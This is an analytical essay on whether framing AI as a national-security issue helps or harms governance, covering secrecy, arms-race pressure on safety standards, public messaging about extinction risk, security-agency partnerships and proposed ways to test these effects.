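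Some people who dislike government secrecy still defend it for AI. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks, by a frequent critic of excessive secrecy, argued that openness could not protect AI laboratories from Chinese spies. It proposed regulating models in tiers. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, while developers of riskier ones would face safety evaluations and mandatory transparency, with secrecy for sensitive assets such as model weights. This is a sensible compromise, provided that the public can see how officials assign models to tiers.

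Appealing to humanity instead of the nation might not solve the problem. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a "global security elite" could claim to protect humanity while serving the interests of the most powerful countries. They cite Bostrom's later work, which they think leads towards constant worldwide surveillance. The danger is remote for now, because no international body has real power over AI. The dialogue between the United States and China, for example, has no binding authority. But a treaty strong enough to halt superintelligence would require inspections, and its designers would have to decide who supervised the inspectors.

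Secrecy can also make a race harder to stop. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control treaties are rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to endanger its security. A government that treats its AI laboratories as military secrets will find it harder to show a rival that it is holding back.

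### Whether arms-race talk weakens safety standards

Long before modern AI, engineers had methods for judging whether a technology was safe enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race is displacing those methods. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, which opposes the rush to put frontier models into military use.

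Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped develop nuclear power. Starr separated two jobs that people often confuse. Technical experts estimate how large a risk is, and society, through its representatives, decides how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also proposed a much lower target for designers.

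Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now do both of Starr's jobs because governments have not set limits. They also criticise these groups for changing the meaning of established terms. In engineering, a safe system does not harm the people and things around it, but AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model follows its makers' intentions. Their third criticism is that fear of falling behind China gives officials a reason to accept systems that would fail the older tests. This could also affect civilians, because military equipment standards sometimes influence civilian ones.

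Starr did this work during a nuclear arms race, which greatly strengthens the argument. Competition with a dangerous rival did not stop American engineers from setting strict limits, so it is a poor excuse for not setting them now. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) adds some recent support, arguing that security standards many years old could have prevented this year's failures in AI testing. That shows that people neglected the standards, but not that they did so out of fear of China. Carelessness would explain the neglect equally well. Even Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar failure.

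The argument also treats fear of a rival and fear of extinction as if they had the same effect, but the first is a reason to deploy AI quickly and the second is a reason to make the limits stricter. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. A 10% chance works out to about one expected death a year for every 100 people, which is 100 times Starr's upper limit. The AI experts' median estimate of 3% by 2100 is about four times the limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about half of it. These estimates are guesses, but anyone who believed the higher ones and applied Starr's method would have to stop deploying AI.

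AI developers can reply that older methods do not fit general-purpose models well. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail because it has one purpose, but nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot to do, so new tests are probably necessary. That reply is weaker when an army chooses a model for a particular job, such as suggesting targets, because engineers can test how often the model gets that job wrong.

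Khlaaf and Myers West show that developers use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, and they give a reason to expect lower standards. Their case would be stronger with examples of military systems that officials approved even though the systems failed tests that other equipment has to pass.

### Attention, money, secrets and votes

Supporters of the security framing hope that fear will make people act. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the Bletchley Park summit. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

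Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, however, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not led to lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot relate the story to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction did.

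Nuclear war had a similar problem. According to the summary of the article on technological lock-in, many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they felt unable to do anything about it. So fear of extinction may influence ministers more than voters, and ministers can lose interest quickly.

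The effect on funding is harder to assess. Hobson and Corry report that wealthy individuals and foundations have given large sums to the study of existential risk. Some of those donors might otherwise have given nothing to research on AI bias, so the totals alone don't show whether the money was diverted from such research or added to overall funding.

The best argument for involving security agencies is that they have access to secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know how the weapon works, and governments classify that information. Companies know how their models behave and which users seem suspicious. TIME published a proposal for partnerships in which people with security clearances would combine the two kinds of knowledge. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for the National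 Security Agency to help frontier developers and data centres detect threats, and for intelligence agencies to watch how quickly foreign rivals are catching up.

These partnerships don't require security agencies to run the whole system, because a civilian regulator could employ a few people with clearances.

The security framing may also help politicians cooperate across party lines. Each of the two main House bills on frontier AI has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. But the sponsors of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, want a civilian department in charge. The parties can apparently agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing that security agencies should oversee it.

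### How to find out whether the framing helps

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments will cooperate better over the long term if they manage risks through ordinary policy instead of naming enemies. This is plausible, but their study examined language, not what governments did afterwards. Better evidence could be gathered for most of the disputed effects.

Researchers could look for crowding out by counting hearings, research grants and enforcement cases on different AI harms before and after an event such as the renaming of Britain's institute. If work on discrimination fell while total spending on AI rose, that would support the critics. If work on both security and discrimination grew, the charge that the security framing distracts from other harms would look wrong for governments as well as for the public.

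Researchers could run an experiment to test how framing affects an AI race. They could give officials identical facts about a powerful AI system, describe it to some as a danger to humanity and to others as a rival's weapon, and ask whether they would accept a mutual pause. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the description changes decisions, at least in an exercise. Historians could later compare those answers with records of what leaders said in private.

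Officials could publish the results of classified model tests after, say, two years. Outsiders could then check whether the government had restricted the most dangerous models or merely those of companies it disliked. To assess safety standards, independent engineers could compare a sample of military AI systems with other equipment used for equally dangerous jobs.

The benefits of the security framing are harder to measure than its costs, because a successful security policy prevents attacks that the public never hears about. If an intelligence agency stopped an AI-assisted attack that a civilian regulator could not have detected, that would be evidence for involving the agency. Governments usually classify such cases, so legislators would need staff with security clearances to count them.
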